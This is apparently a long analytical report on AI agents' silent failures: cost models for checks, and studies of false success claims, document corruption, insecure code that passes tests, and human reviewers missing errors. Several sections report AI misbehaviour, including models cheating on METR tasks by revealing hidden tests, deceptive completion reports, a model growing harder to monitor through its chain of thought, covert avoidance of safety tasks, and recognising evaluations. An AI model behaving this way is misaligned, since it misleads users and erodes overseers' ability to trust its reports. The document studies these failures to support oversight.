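Suppose a check detects 91% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of correct work, as in Basu's test. Applied to 1,000 order updates with 20 errors, it would raise about 18 true alarms and 39 false ones. At $10 each, the false alarms add only 39 cents per update, which raises the required accuracy at a 90% detection rate from 95.4% to 95.8%. The effect on attention may matter more, because clerks who find that two in three alarms are false may start to approve everything. False alarms also add up across checks, so nine independent checks that each flag 1% of correct updates would together flag 8.6% of them.

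Checks with a precise target help. When Rodrigues and colleagues doubled all the permitted tolerances in the design experiment, 20 of the 22 silent failures from the agents that worked in one go still failed. Most errors were gross, such as a missing recess or a hole in the wrong place, so the exact tolerance hardly mattered. Their test of an independent checker was less encouraging. When a separate instance of the same model had to approve each part, silent failures fell to four, but the checker withheld 11 correct parts, and the system claimed completion on only 57% of attempts, compared with 81% under the simpler rule.

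The time these checks add varies widely. Comparing a response with its receipts took Basu's system less than 15 milliseconds. Having an agent measure before making a claim used about 13 times as much input text and twice as much output as writing the part in one go, because the agent took several turns. Waiting for a customer to reply can take a day. If an order ships tomorrow, the firm can save the change now and let the customer object before packing, but a payment that leaves immediately has to be checked first.

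### The upkeep of checks

Somebody has to write the checks and update them whenever a form, a price rule or a database changes. With 1,000 updates a month, the redesigned workflow saves the wholesaler $2,820 a month before the cost of the checks, which could pay for some of a programmer's time. With 100 updates a month, it saves $282, and keeping the clerks is probably cheaper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that much tool-calling software lacks checks that a call did what the agent claimed. Rejecting badly formatted requests is relatively mature, but those errors were mostly visible already.

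Recording every action also creates a risk. *Actions with Receipts* warns that receipt logs can retain sensitive content and details that identify people, so a firm has to control who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

The more serious limitation is that people write checks for errors they have already thought of. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the rules in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them, while rules added afterwards would block a repeat of 13. The zero partly reflects how Wu chose the cases, since an error that the rules caught would never have become a silent incident. But 12 of the 15 involved something that no rule covered, and in the wider record people found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output. So a detection rate of 0.9 measured on familiar errors will probably overstate how many new ones the checks catch, and somebody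 still needs to read a sample of finished work.

Rodrigues and colleagues had the same problem with their own measurements. Their original checks passed a plate with holes that stopped partway through, because they didn't cover depth. After adding stricter checks and regrading 519 attempts, they found 17 more silent failures.

### Checks that quietly stop running

A check that has stopped running reports no errors, so its results look the same as when the work is good. Wu's system had 67 checks that ran empty code for months and passed every time, because the program looked for their instructions in the wrong field. In another case, checks that crashed had the status "error", but the summary counted only those with the status "fail", so it listed every rule as holding.

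If the wholesaler's new checks stopped this way, *d* would fall back to 0.5, and the firm would lose $5.10 on each update while believing it was gaining $2.82. The number of reported errors would also fall, so a manager might well conclude that the agent had improved.

A workflow can make this harder to miss by counting the checks that ran, comparing that count with the number that should have run, and treating a missing result as a failure. Rhodes similarly sends a case to a judge whenever a check crashes or lacks a field it needs, so a broken check costs a little money instead of approving bad work. Wu also tests each new check by breaking the thing it guards and confirming that the alarm goes off, which is how he found the 67 empty ones. A wholesaler could do the same, for example by submitting a test order each morning with a total that doesn't match. If no clerk has received an alert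 by nine o'clock, the checks have stopped working, and the agent should stop saving changes until someone repairs them.

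## The case that better models will make silent errors rare

Someone has to write and maintain every check in the wholesaler's new workflow. People who are counting on better models doubt that this work is worth doing, because they expect agents to make so few mistakes that most safeguards will cost more than the errors they catch.

### Fewer errors at the same detection rate

If the detection rate *d* stays the same, uncaught errors fall in proportion to total errors. When checks catch half the errors, an order agent that errs on 2% of updates lets through ten errors per thousand updates. Redesigning the workflow to raise *d* to 0.9 cuts that to two. A new model that errs on 0.4% of updates also cuts it to two, without the wholesaler having to change the workflow.

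A better model can also make fewer mistakes that no rule covers, such as misunderstood requests. The improvement applies to every job the firm gives the model, whereas a rule that compares order totals doesn't help with expense claims.

Checks lose value as errors get rarer. At a 2% error rate, raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 saves the wholesaler $7.92 per update in expected losses. At 0.2%, it saves 79 cents per update, or $79 a month for a firm that makes 100 updates a month, which isn't enough to pay a programmer to maintain the rules.

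### Training models to admit failure

Developers can also raise *d* by training a model to report its failures, which turns silent errors into visible ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes how OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't finish them. The tasks included coding jobs without network access, searches with a disabled tool and questions about a missing image.

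OpenAI tested whether the training had worked by measuring how often the reasoning version of GPT-5 and an earlier model, o3, gave deceptive responses in similar situations.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle in the way | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing task with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI also ran an automated monitor over conversations typical of real use. The monitor read each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate set of conversations, about 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught about 84% of the deceptive conversations.

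OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the trend continuing a year later. One test counts misleading statements in a model's final message after a coding task, including false reports of completed actions or verification. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made them four times as often as Astra. In another test, where the task called for a search but the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra.

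GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model from the same generation as Astra, did better still on slightly updated versions of the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates were nearly eight and nearly 16 times as high as GPT-6 Sol's. But GPT-6 Sol was not clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking tasks and was slightly worse at debugging research experiments, so the gain in honest reporting probably came from training aimed at it rather than from greater ability. Anthropic has also reported fewer misleading claims of success from its Claude Opus 4.8 model.

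### How much the developers' numbers prove

OpenAI designed these tests, ran them and chose which models to compare. It picked coding tasks likely to elicit dishonesty, and it warns that the rates don't match those in real use. It also left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception, so its customers may see false reports less often than they occurred in the tests.

The improvement is smaller on ordinary work. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last turn of 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then flagged misbehaviour and graded its severity. Low-severity flags, which typically mark behaviour such as overclaiming success, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, a 30% drop compared with 75% on the coding test. These flags also cover other misbehaviour, so neither share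 of tasks is a rate of false reports.

The difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to wait for better models. If the wholesaler's error rate fell by 30% with each release, it would take four releases to get from 2% to the 0.5% that an unchecked agent needs. If it fell by 75%, it would take one.

Some of the 30% drop in flags may also reflect weaker detection. The monitor relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. If a monitor's detection rate fell from 84% to 59%, flags would fall by 30% with no change in behaviour. There is no evidence of a decline that steep, and OpenAI's findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But comparing two models by their flags requires knowing how well the monitor works on each.

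Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo told OpenAI that such low rates weren't substantial evidence of good behaviour, partly because Astra so often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting.

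The year before, GPT-5 had done worse than o3 on one of Apollo's tests, despite its progress on OpenAI's. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs and o3 in none, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*. When the instructions pushed the model strongly towards a goal, the rates were 21% and 1%. o3 was more deceptive on Apollo's other tests.

Most of these tests measure false reports, which are only some of the silent errors. An agent can also put the wrong region's sales in a table without any deception, and factual accuracy is a better guide to mistakes like that. In OpenAI's tests on typical ChatGPT questions with web browsing, GPT-5 gave 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than o3 did. On short factual questions without the web, the share of wrong answers fell only from 46% with o3 to 40% with GPT-5, mostly because GPT-5 sometimes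 declined to answer.

### When a capability score includes false passes

The usual evidence that models make fewer errors is that they pass more automated tests, but work that contains a silent error can pass a test too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

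GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate depended on how METR counted those runs:

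- Counted as failures, which is METR's normal practice, they gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40).
- Left out altogether, they gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- Counted as successes, they gave more than 270 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, so the same runs could make GPT-5.6 Sol look ordinary or more than 20 times better, depending on how cheating is counted. Runs that use a forbidden shortcut fairly clearly shouldn't count as successes, but METR could only apply that rule to the cheating it detected.

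Undetected false passes can make a model look more reliable when it isn't. Suppose an older model visibly fails ten of 100 tests and passes one by cheating, while its successor visibly fails five and passes six by cheating. Each gets 11 wrong, but the score rises from 90 to 95. A buyer would conclude that the error rate had halved, when the number of silent errors had risen from one to six.

Training could well reduce visible errors faster than silent ones, because it discourages the errors that graders catch and may reinforce the ones they miss. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5 report that models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

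METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so overt, because OpenAI was evidently able to detect it. It warned that if future models showed much less misbehaviour, they might have learned to evade detection. Astra came out ten weeks later with fewer flags and a less revealing chain of thought. That is what one would see if OpenAI's training had worked, and also what one would see if the model had become harder to monitor. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.)

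### The release OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to users.

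Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Working for longer while reporting less reliably on what it did is a bad combination for a user who sees only the final message. OpenAI doesn't yet know what caused the regression. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

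OpenAI tested for false reports, found them and held the model back, so people who trust developers to solve the problem have a fair point. But users were protected in this case by a check that caught errors, and the newer model made more errors than the older one.

The next release was only a partial recovery. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models it released in November performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". If the wholesaler's agent found that the warehouse had locked an order and left that out of its message, that would be a silent error.

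Training can also teach a model to fail silently. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI investigated complaints about GPT-6 Astra and found that the model silently stopped work on some safety research tasks instead of openly refusing. The model completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in safety scenarios and 16% in comparable scenarios about capabilities. OpenAI suspects that safety training accidentally rewarded covert avoidance, and it found one grader that scored a hidden refusal higher than an open one. It found no evidence that the model was deliberately sabotaging research.

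Developers add tests for the problems they discover. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI was testing for two deceptive behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1, including using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, on an article OpenAI published in December, reports that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can recognise the tests and adjust their answers.

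### What has to stay true

Uncaught errors fall as fast as total errors only if silent errors fall at least as fast as visible ones. Otherwise the detection rate *d* drops as the model improves. Workflows with good checks can tolerate the smallest drop. If checks catch 90% of errors and a new model makes half as many, a fall in *d* to 80% leaves the number of uncaught errors unchanged.

Even if uncaught errors fall, the agent may not be reliable enough. Suppose the order agent's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but most of the errors that disappear are visible, so *d* drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Uncaught errors fall only from ten per thousand to eight. An error rate of 1% would almost be low enough if *d* were still 0.5, but with *d* at 0.2 the wholesaler loses about $3 per update.

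The case also depends on people not relaxing their checking faster than the agent improves. In Lijo's model, a worker who weighs checking time against missed defects relaxes just enough to cancel the improvement. Developers encourage some of this relaxation. For example, OpenAI told users at Astra's launch that they could delegate "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". Experiments can test whether people become less vigilant when errors are rare.

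Checking less is sometimes the right response. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the wholesaler drops a check that cost $1 per update, which lowers *d* from 0.9 to 0.5. Uncaught errors rise from 2 to 2.5 per thousand updates, but the total cost of errors and checking falls from $3.18 to $2.53 per update. The wholesaler is better off, provided the 0.5% is accurate. If that figure counts only reported errors and the true rate is 1%, errors cost $5.05 per update, slightly more than the agent saves.

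For silent errors to become rare, the work also has to stay much the same. A model with an 11-hour time horizon fails about half of the 11-hour tasks it attempts, and a successor with a 22-hour horizon will fail about half of the 22-hour tasks. A firm that gives each new model longer jobs may therefore see no fall in its error rate, and a silent error in a longer job can spoil more work before anyone finds it. Order updates don't get harder when a new model comes out, so the wholesaler has better reason than most to expect its errors to become rare. It would still need to compare a sample of updates with the customers' original orders before switching off any checks.

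## How often agents fail without showing it

All five positions depend partly on how many of an agent's failures are silent. Besides the developers' own figures, there are four studies from 2026 by people who didn't build the models they tested. They cover customer service, document editing, security repairs and one system in daily use. Only the customer service study directly measures the share of failures that are silent.

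### Customer-service agents that claim success

Advani used public records of agents attempting tasks in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or return an item. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the state the task calls for, so an agent can't pass just by saying it completed the task. The 9,876 runs came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 runs failed.

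Advani then sorted the failures by the agent's last message. A program searched that message for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully" or "you're all set", and for phrases that admit a problem or hand the case over, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A failure with only the first kind of phrase counted as a false success, and one with only the second kind as an honest failure. Failures with both kinds or neither counted as ambiguous.

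| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failures (for retail, Advani's text gives 48% instead of 47%). In airline and retail, about one run in ten ended with the wrong database state and a message claiming success.

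The phrase matching seems sound for unambiguous cases, since a human reader agreed with it on 91.5% of 200 sampled failures. But that sample left out the ambiguous cases. If those were all silent, the silent share would be 62% in airline and about 71% in retail.

The label also covers two different mistakes. Advani defines false success as a claim about an action that never happened, but the program applies the label to any failed task with a confident message. An agent that refunds the wrong amount and truthfully reports the refund gets the same label as one that invents a refund. Both may fool the customer, but reading the record back reveals only the invented refund.

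### Why telecom looks so different

In airline and retail, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state of the system too, and only 15 of the 442 failures were false successes. An agent plausibly has more trouble closing a case with a false claim when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain in the data where the customer can check, and it differs from the others in many ways.

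The phrase list may also have contributed to the gap, since it fits refunds and bookings better than troubleshooting. A closing message such as "your data should work now" matches no phrase on the list. But this can't explain the whole gap, because in 79% of the telecom failures the agent admitted a problem or handed the case over without claiming success. At most 21% could have been silent.

A gap of that size would matter a great deal to a buyer. Suppose the wholesaler's costs applied to both domains, and staff caught every failure except the false successes. Agents would then need to be about 98.9% accurate in retail and 88.5% in telecom. The retail agents succeeded in only 77.8% of runs, so they would fall short, while the telecom agents succeeded in 89.1% and would just meet the requirement. If the ambiguous failures also went uncaught, the telecom requirement would rise to 97.7%, and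 the telecom agents would fall short too.

### Coding agents that report their own status

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. An agent finishes a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its prose. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they wrote a status.

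That figure needs more caution than the one for customer service. The runs used GPT-4o-generation models, and Advani kept only two of the four agent designs. The other two always wrote "success" when they finished, so their status carried no information. An agent design that can't report failure is worse for a buyer than one that sometimes does.

Advani also left out 1,042 runs, among the two remaining designs, in which the agent stopped without writing any status. These runs are arguably visible failures, because someone waiting for a status would notice that none had arrived. Counting them that way, and assuming that none had completed the task, lowers the silent share to about 49%, close to the airline and retail figures.

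False success made up a larger share of failures on easier tasks, falling from 88.2% at the lowest difficulty level to 70.1% at the highest. The share also varied by app, from 94.5% on Spotify tasks to 65.2% on Amazon tasks, which require concrete actions such as placing an order. Agents presumably fail less often on easy tasks, but a firm that sends only the difficult ones to a reviewer would miss the failures that are most likely to be silent.

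### Asking another model whether the agent succeeded

Advani tested whether language models could find false successes, which would save people from reading every run. The test used five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with five different prompts on a sample of 295 tau2-bench runs. No judge reached an AUROC of 0.65 in separating false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance. The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent's closing message was hidden from it. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent never had, didn't help.

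The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, the best AUROC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse as it got more information. With a reminder that tasks requiring changes can't succeed if the agent only reads data, its AUROC was 0.27, meaning it usually ranked failed runs above successful ones.

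A much simpler program did better, reaching an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It counts words and word pairs in the record of a run, and a standard statistical model learns from labelled examples which of them tend to accompany false success.

When the program flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms. If 1,000 runs contained 70 false successes, a reviewer would read the 100 flagged runs and find about 50 of them. That is a large gain for a program that takes about a millisecond per run, but the other 20, or 2% of all runs, would go undetected.

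Closing phrases defined the labels, so the program could have scored well just by learning those phrases. To test for this, Advani trained it on everything except the closing message, and its AUROC on a random split of the data fell only from 0.934 to 0.924.

A firm couldn't use the classifier without adapting it to its own domain, though. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC was below 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the AUROC of a simple version to between 0.79 and 0.83. The classifier is most useful for mistakes that a database query can't detect, such as a refund to the wrong card.

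### Documents that decay over repeated edits

An agent can also do damage without claiming anything false. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents from 52 professional domains such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. They had 19 models edit these documents repeatedly and measured how much of the content survived.

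Each test pairs an edit with its inverse. A model might split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then in a fresh session merge the files back into date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so no expert has to write the correct answer. A program written for each domain compares the two versions by meaning, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg isn't penalised, but changing it to 800 g is. The main experiment chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

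After two edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost between 3% and 6% of the content. After 20, they lost about 25% on average, while all 19 models lost an average of 50%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping at least 98%.

The losses were concentrated in a few bad edits. About 80% of the total came from round trips in which a document lost at least ten points at once. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such loss. For Gemini, that is a rate of roughly one round trip in 20, so a user who tries an assistant on three or four edits and finds nothing wrong has learned little about how it will do over a month.

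The 25% figure spread widely, and the researchers later published a clarification. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test of long chains of edits with little human checking, and says it doesn't measure task success, user outcomes or a model's overall capability. It puts the loss for strong models at 19% to 34%, and below 1% for Python. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. The researchers tested tools only in a basic set-up, where four GPT models did about six points worse on average than without them.

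Laban and colleagues call the errors silent, but nobody in the simulation read the documents, so the experiment can't show how many of them a user would have noticed. A reader might well spot some of the ten-point losses. The method also undercounts errors, because it misses wrong edits that the return trip undoes. If a model files a travel expense under "equipment", merging the files may put the entry back where it was, and the ledger would be scored as correct. But a user who asked for expenses by category would have received a wrong total.

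### Security flaws behind passing tests

In software, an agent is usually taken to have succeeded if its code passes the tests. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for code that passed but was still insecure. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, four of which divide the work among several agents with roles such as planner and reviewer. Some tasks were to write a secure version of unsafe code, and others were to repair a known vulnerability in real software. This produced 1,030 usable runs.

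A run counted as a candidate silent failure if the code passed the available functional checks but a security scanner or a risk score flagged it. The researchers reviewed all 252 candidates by hand, dismissed 82 as false alarms and confirmed 170 as silent failures, 39 of which were partial defences that an attacker could plausibly get around.

In one task, the code built a shell command from outside input, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed. Of the 170 confirmed failures, 48% were omissions like this one. In another 31%, the repair introduced a new weakness, such as a password written into the code. The remaining 21% were inadequate defences. The researchers rated 22 of the failures as critical.

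The reviewing agents rarely flagged the weakness before it reached the final version. Using different frameworks didn't help much either. On 26 tasks, three or more frameworks left the same type of weakness in the code, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 cases. All seven frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the shared model may explain much of the overlap.

The 170 cases are 16.5% of the runs, but Bai and colleagues don't present that as a general rate. They chose the later tasks partly to find more examples of the patterns they had already seen, which could push the figure up or down. The scanner also misses some weaknesses, so they consider the count conservative for the runs they studied.

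Tests would have counted all 170 as successes, so they are harder to find than Advani's false successes, which the benchmark had already marked as failures. Customer-service benchmarks also count some flawed runs as successes. Advani cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check, in 27% to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of tau2-bench had scored as successful. A silent share calculated only from failed runs excludes these runs.

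### Eight weeks of incidents in one system

Benchmarks end when the task does, so they can't show how long a silent failure lasts. Wu's log of incidents can. It covers a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs for one user, including digests and analyses sent to his phone. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Between April and June 2026, Wu wrote up 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal. He sorts them by how the error escaped notice:

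- **Quirks of the environment (1 incident).** Correct code behaved differently on the computer that ran the system than on the one where Wu had developed it.
- **Wrong assumptions (4).** One program looked for a file in three places, found it in none of them and ran without its filter for five days.
- **Swallowed or diluted errors (5).** An evening digest failed two days running because a provider's free quota had run out. The error passed through three programs, each of which dropped some detail, and the alert that reached Wu said only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway".
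- **Fabrication (4).** These are the fail-plausible cases, such as a digest that announced the public release of a software version that existed only in Wu's own change log.
- **Skipped steps and blind diagnostics (8).** A new daily job was finished and tested but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule.

The silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, the operating system had been blocking a backup to an external disk. The shortest began when the agent accidentally turned off replies by saving notes in a file that controlled whether the assistant answered messages. The user got no answers for 13 hours, even though every component was working as designed.

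People found roughly 70% of the logged failures by reading the output, but this figure understates how well the tests worked because the log omits failures that a test caught in time. For the same reason, the log isn't enough to determine what share of all failures were silent. It also omits failures that nobody had discovered by June, so some may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days.

Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, which also drafted the paper, and no independent reader checked their work. He acknowledges that an unusually attentive operator may explain the 70%. In a firm where nobody reads the output closely, people would probably have found fewer of these failures, and later.

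### What each study counts as silent

| Study | What counts as silent | Measured against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | The database is wrong and the agent's message claims success | Failed runs | 45–48% in airline and retail, 3% in telecom |
| Advani, AppWorld | The task failed and the agent wrote "success" | Failed runs with a status | 75.8% |
| Laban and colleagues | Edits damaged the content and nobody checked | Document content after 20 edits | About 25% lost by frontier models |
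| Bai and colleagues | The code passes its tests but has a confirmed security weakness | All runs | 16.5% |
| Wu | The system failed while automated indicators looked normal | Nothing (silent incidents only) | 22 incidents |

These results can't be averaged, because a different observer misses the error in each study. In Advani's customer-service runs, the customer misses it, having only the agent's statements to go on. In the security study, the test suite misses it, though an engineer who read the code might have noticed the unsafe call immediately. In Wu's system, the monitoring software misses it, but the user would almost certainly have noticed 13 hours without a reply, so that incident was a visible failure by the definition used for the wholesaler.

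Advani's figures come closest to measuring the detection rate *d* in the loss formula. If a firm relies on the agent's own message to learn of a failure, *d* is at most the share of failures that aren't false successes. That share is about 0.55 for airline tasks and 0.53 for retail tasks, and it drops to 0.38 and 0.28 if people also mistake the ambiguous messages for reports of success. The wholesaler's starting assumption of 0.5 therefore looks reasonable, perhaps a little high, for an agent that works alone on records the customer can't see.

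### Whether the share falls with newer models

The newest model in the four studies is from March 2026. There seems to be no published repeat of the false-success study or DELEGATE-52 on models from late 2026, so the evidence about any trend is indirect.

Among the fairly recent models Advani compared on tau2-bench, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 30% to 35% for the two Claude models and 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. If two agents each fail on 50 tasks in 1,000, the one with GPT-5.2's share produces about seven false successes and the one with Qwen's share about 40.

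GPT-5.2's low share fits OpenAI's account of training its models to admit failure, though one model isn't enough to show that the training was the cause. Qwen produced false successes despite reasoning at length. Its reasoning in those cases averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for other models, and it tended to explain why the request should have worked without checking whether it had.

The older models on AppWorld had silent shares between 67% and 89%, higher than most of the tau2-bench results. Advani warns against comparing the two benchmarks because the tasks and models differ, so the lower tau2-bench figures may not reflect improvement.

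DELEGATE-52 gives the best evidence that total errors are falling. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. But weaker models mostly deleted content, while frontier models mostly altered it. A bookkeeper may notice that a third of the ledger is missing, but an altered amount looks like any other amount. Newer models may therefore do much less damage, with a larger share of it going unnoticed.

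Better models would also have prevented only some of the failures in Wu's log. Four of the 22 incidents involved fabrication, and in one of those an ordinary program produced the false report after the model call failed. Most of the others came from the software around the model, such as a missing schedule entry or a blocked backup. Those faults would remain after a firm switched to a better model, unless somebody found them.

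## Whether people catch plausible errors

If about half of an agent's failures don't show up in its own messages, human review is useful only if reviewers find most of those failures. In experiments where researchers planted plausible errors, reviewers typically caught between a quarter and a half of them.

### Programmers and a flawed coding agent

The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence. Its 36 participants each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, silently flawed in another and visibly broken in the third, in an order that varied between participants. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent about it. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had done.

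Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%, with 27.8% fixed in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues give no matching figure for visible failures, saying only that participants readily identified them. Nobody could hand in a task until the checks passed, so the rate would have been close to 100% by design. The difference would probably be smaller in an office where people can ignore a failed check.

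Few people missed the silent defects because they didn't check at all. The 43 that went unfixed break down as follows:

- In six cases, the participant relied on the supplied checks alone.
- In 23, they checked in a generic way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In five, they tested for a plausible problem, but not the one the code had.
- In five, they produced output that exposed the defect and didn't recognise what it meant.
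- In four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

In one task, the code had to add up members' charges and refunds, but the flawed version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed the error. In another task, the code had to merge overlapping class times in the same room, but the flawed version also merged back-to-back classes. Someone had to test a class that started the minute another ended to notice this. Only one of 12 participants fixed it.

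Participants' confidence differed little between the defects they fixed and those they missed. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones. Seeing their results didn't make participants' second-round ratings noticeably more accurate. A manager who double-checks only the approvals that reviewers feel unsure about would therefore skip most of the faulty ones.

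Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more informative, but only when each answer was compared with the same person's other answers. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they caught. Keystroke rates and cursor movements didn't distinguish people who fixed a defect from those who missed it, and those who fixed it spent more of the task not typing (62%, compared with 43%).

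### Alertness after a visible failure

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. Seeing the failure seems to have made them little more careful with later work, although one person interviewed before the experiment said that an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

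Timing seemed to matter. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came immediately after the visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly restored people's attention and that a single success undid the effect.

The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people. The 9.1% catch rate is also suspiciously low. If alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to around 39%, the rate among participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round. Some of the drop is therefore probably chance.

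### Experts who knew the AI could be wrong

Only seven of the programmers called themselves advanced, so experts might do better. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested 12 people with teaching experience on an AI system that scores teaching videos. The experts first scored 12 videos on ten criteria without help. Then they saw the AI's score and reasoning for each criterion and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away on a five-point scale, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to use. The instructions said that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

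If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest possible on a five-point scale. They gave neutral ratings to some of the four-point errors they missed, rather than agreeing with them.

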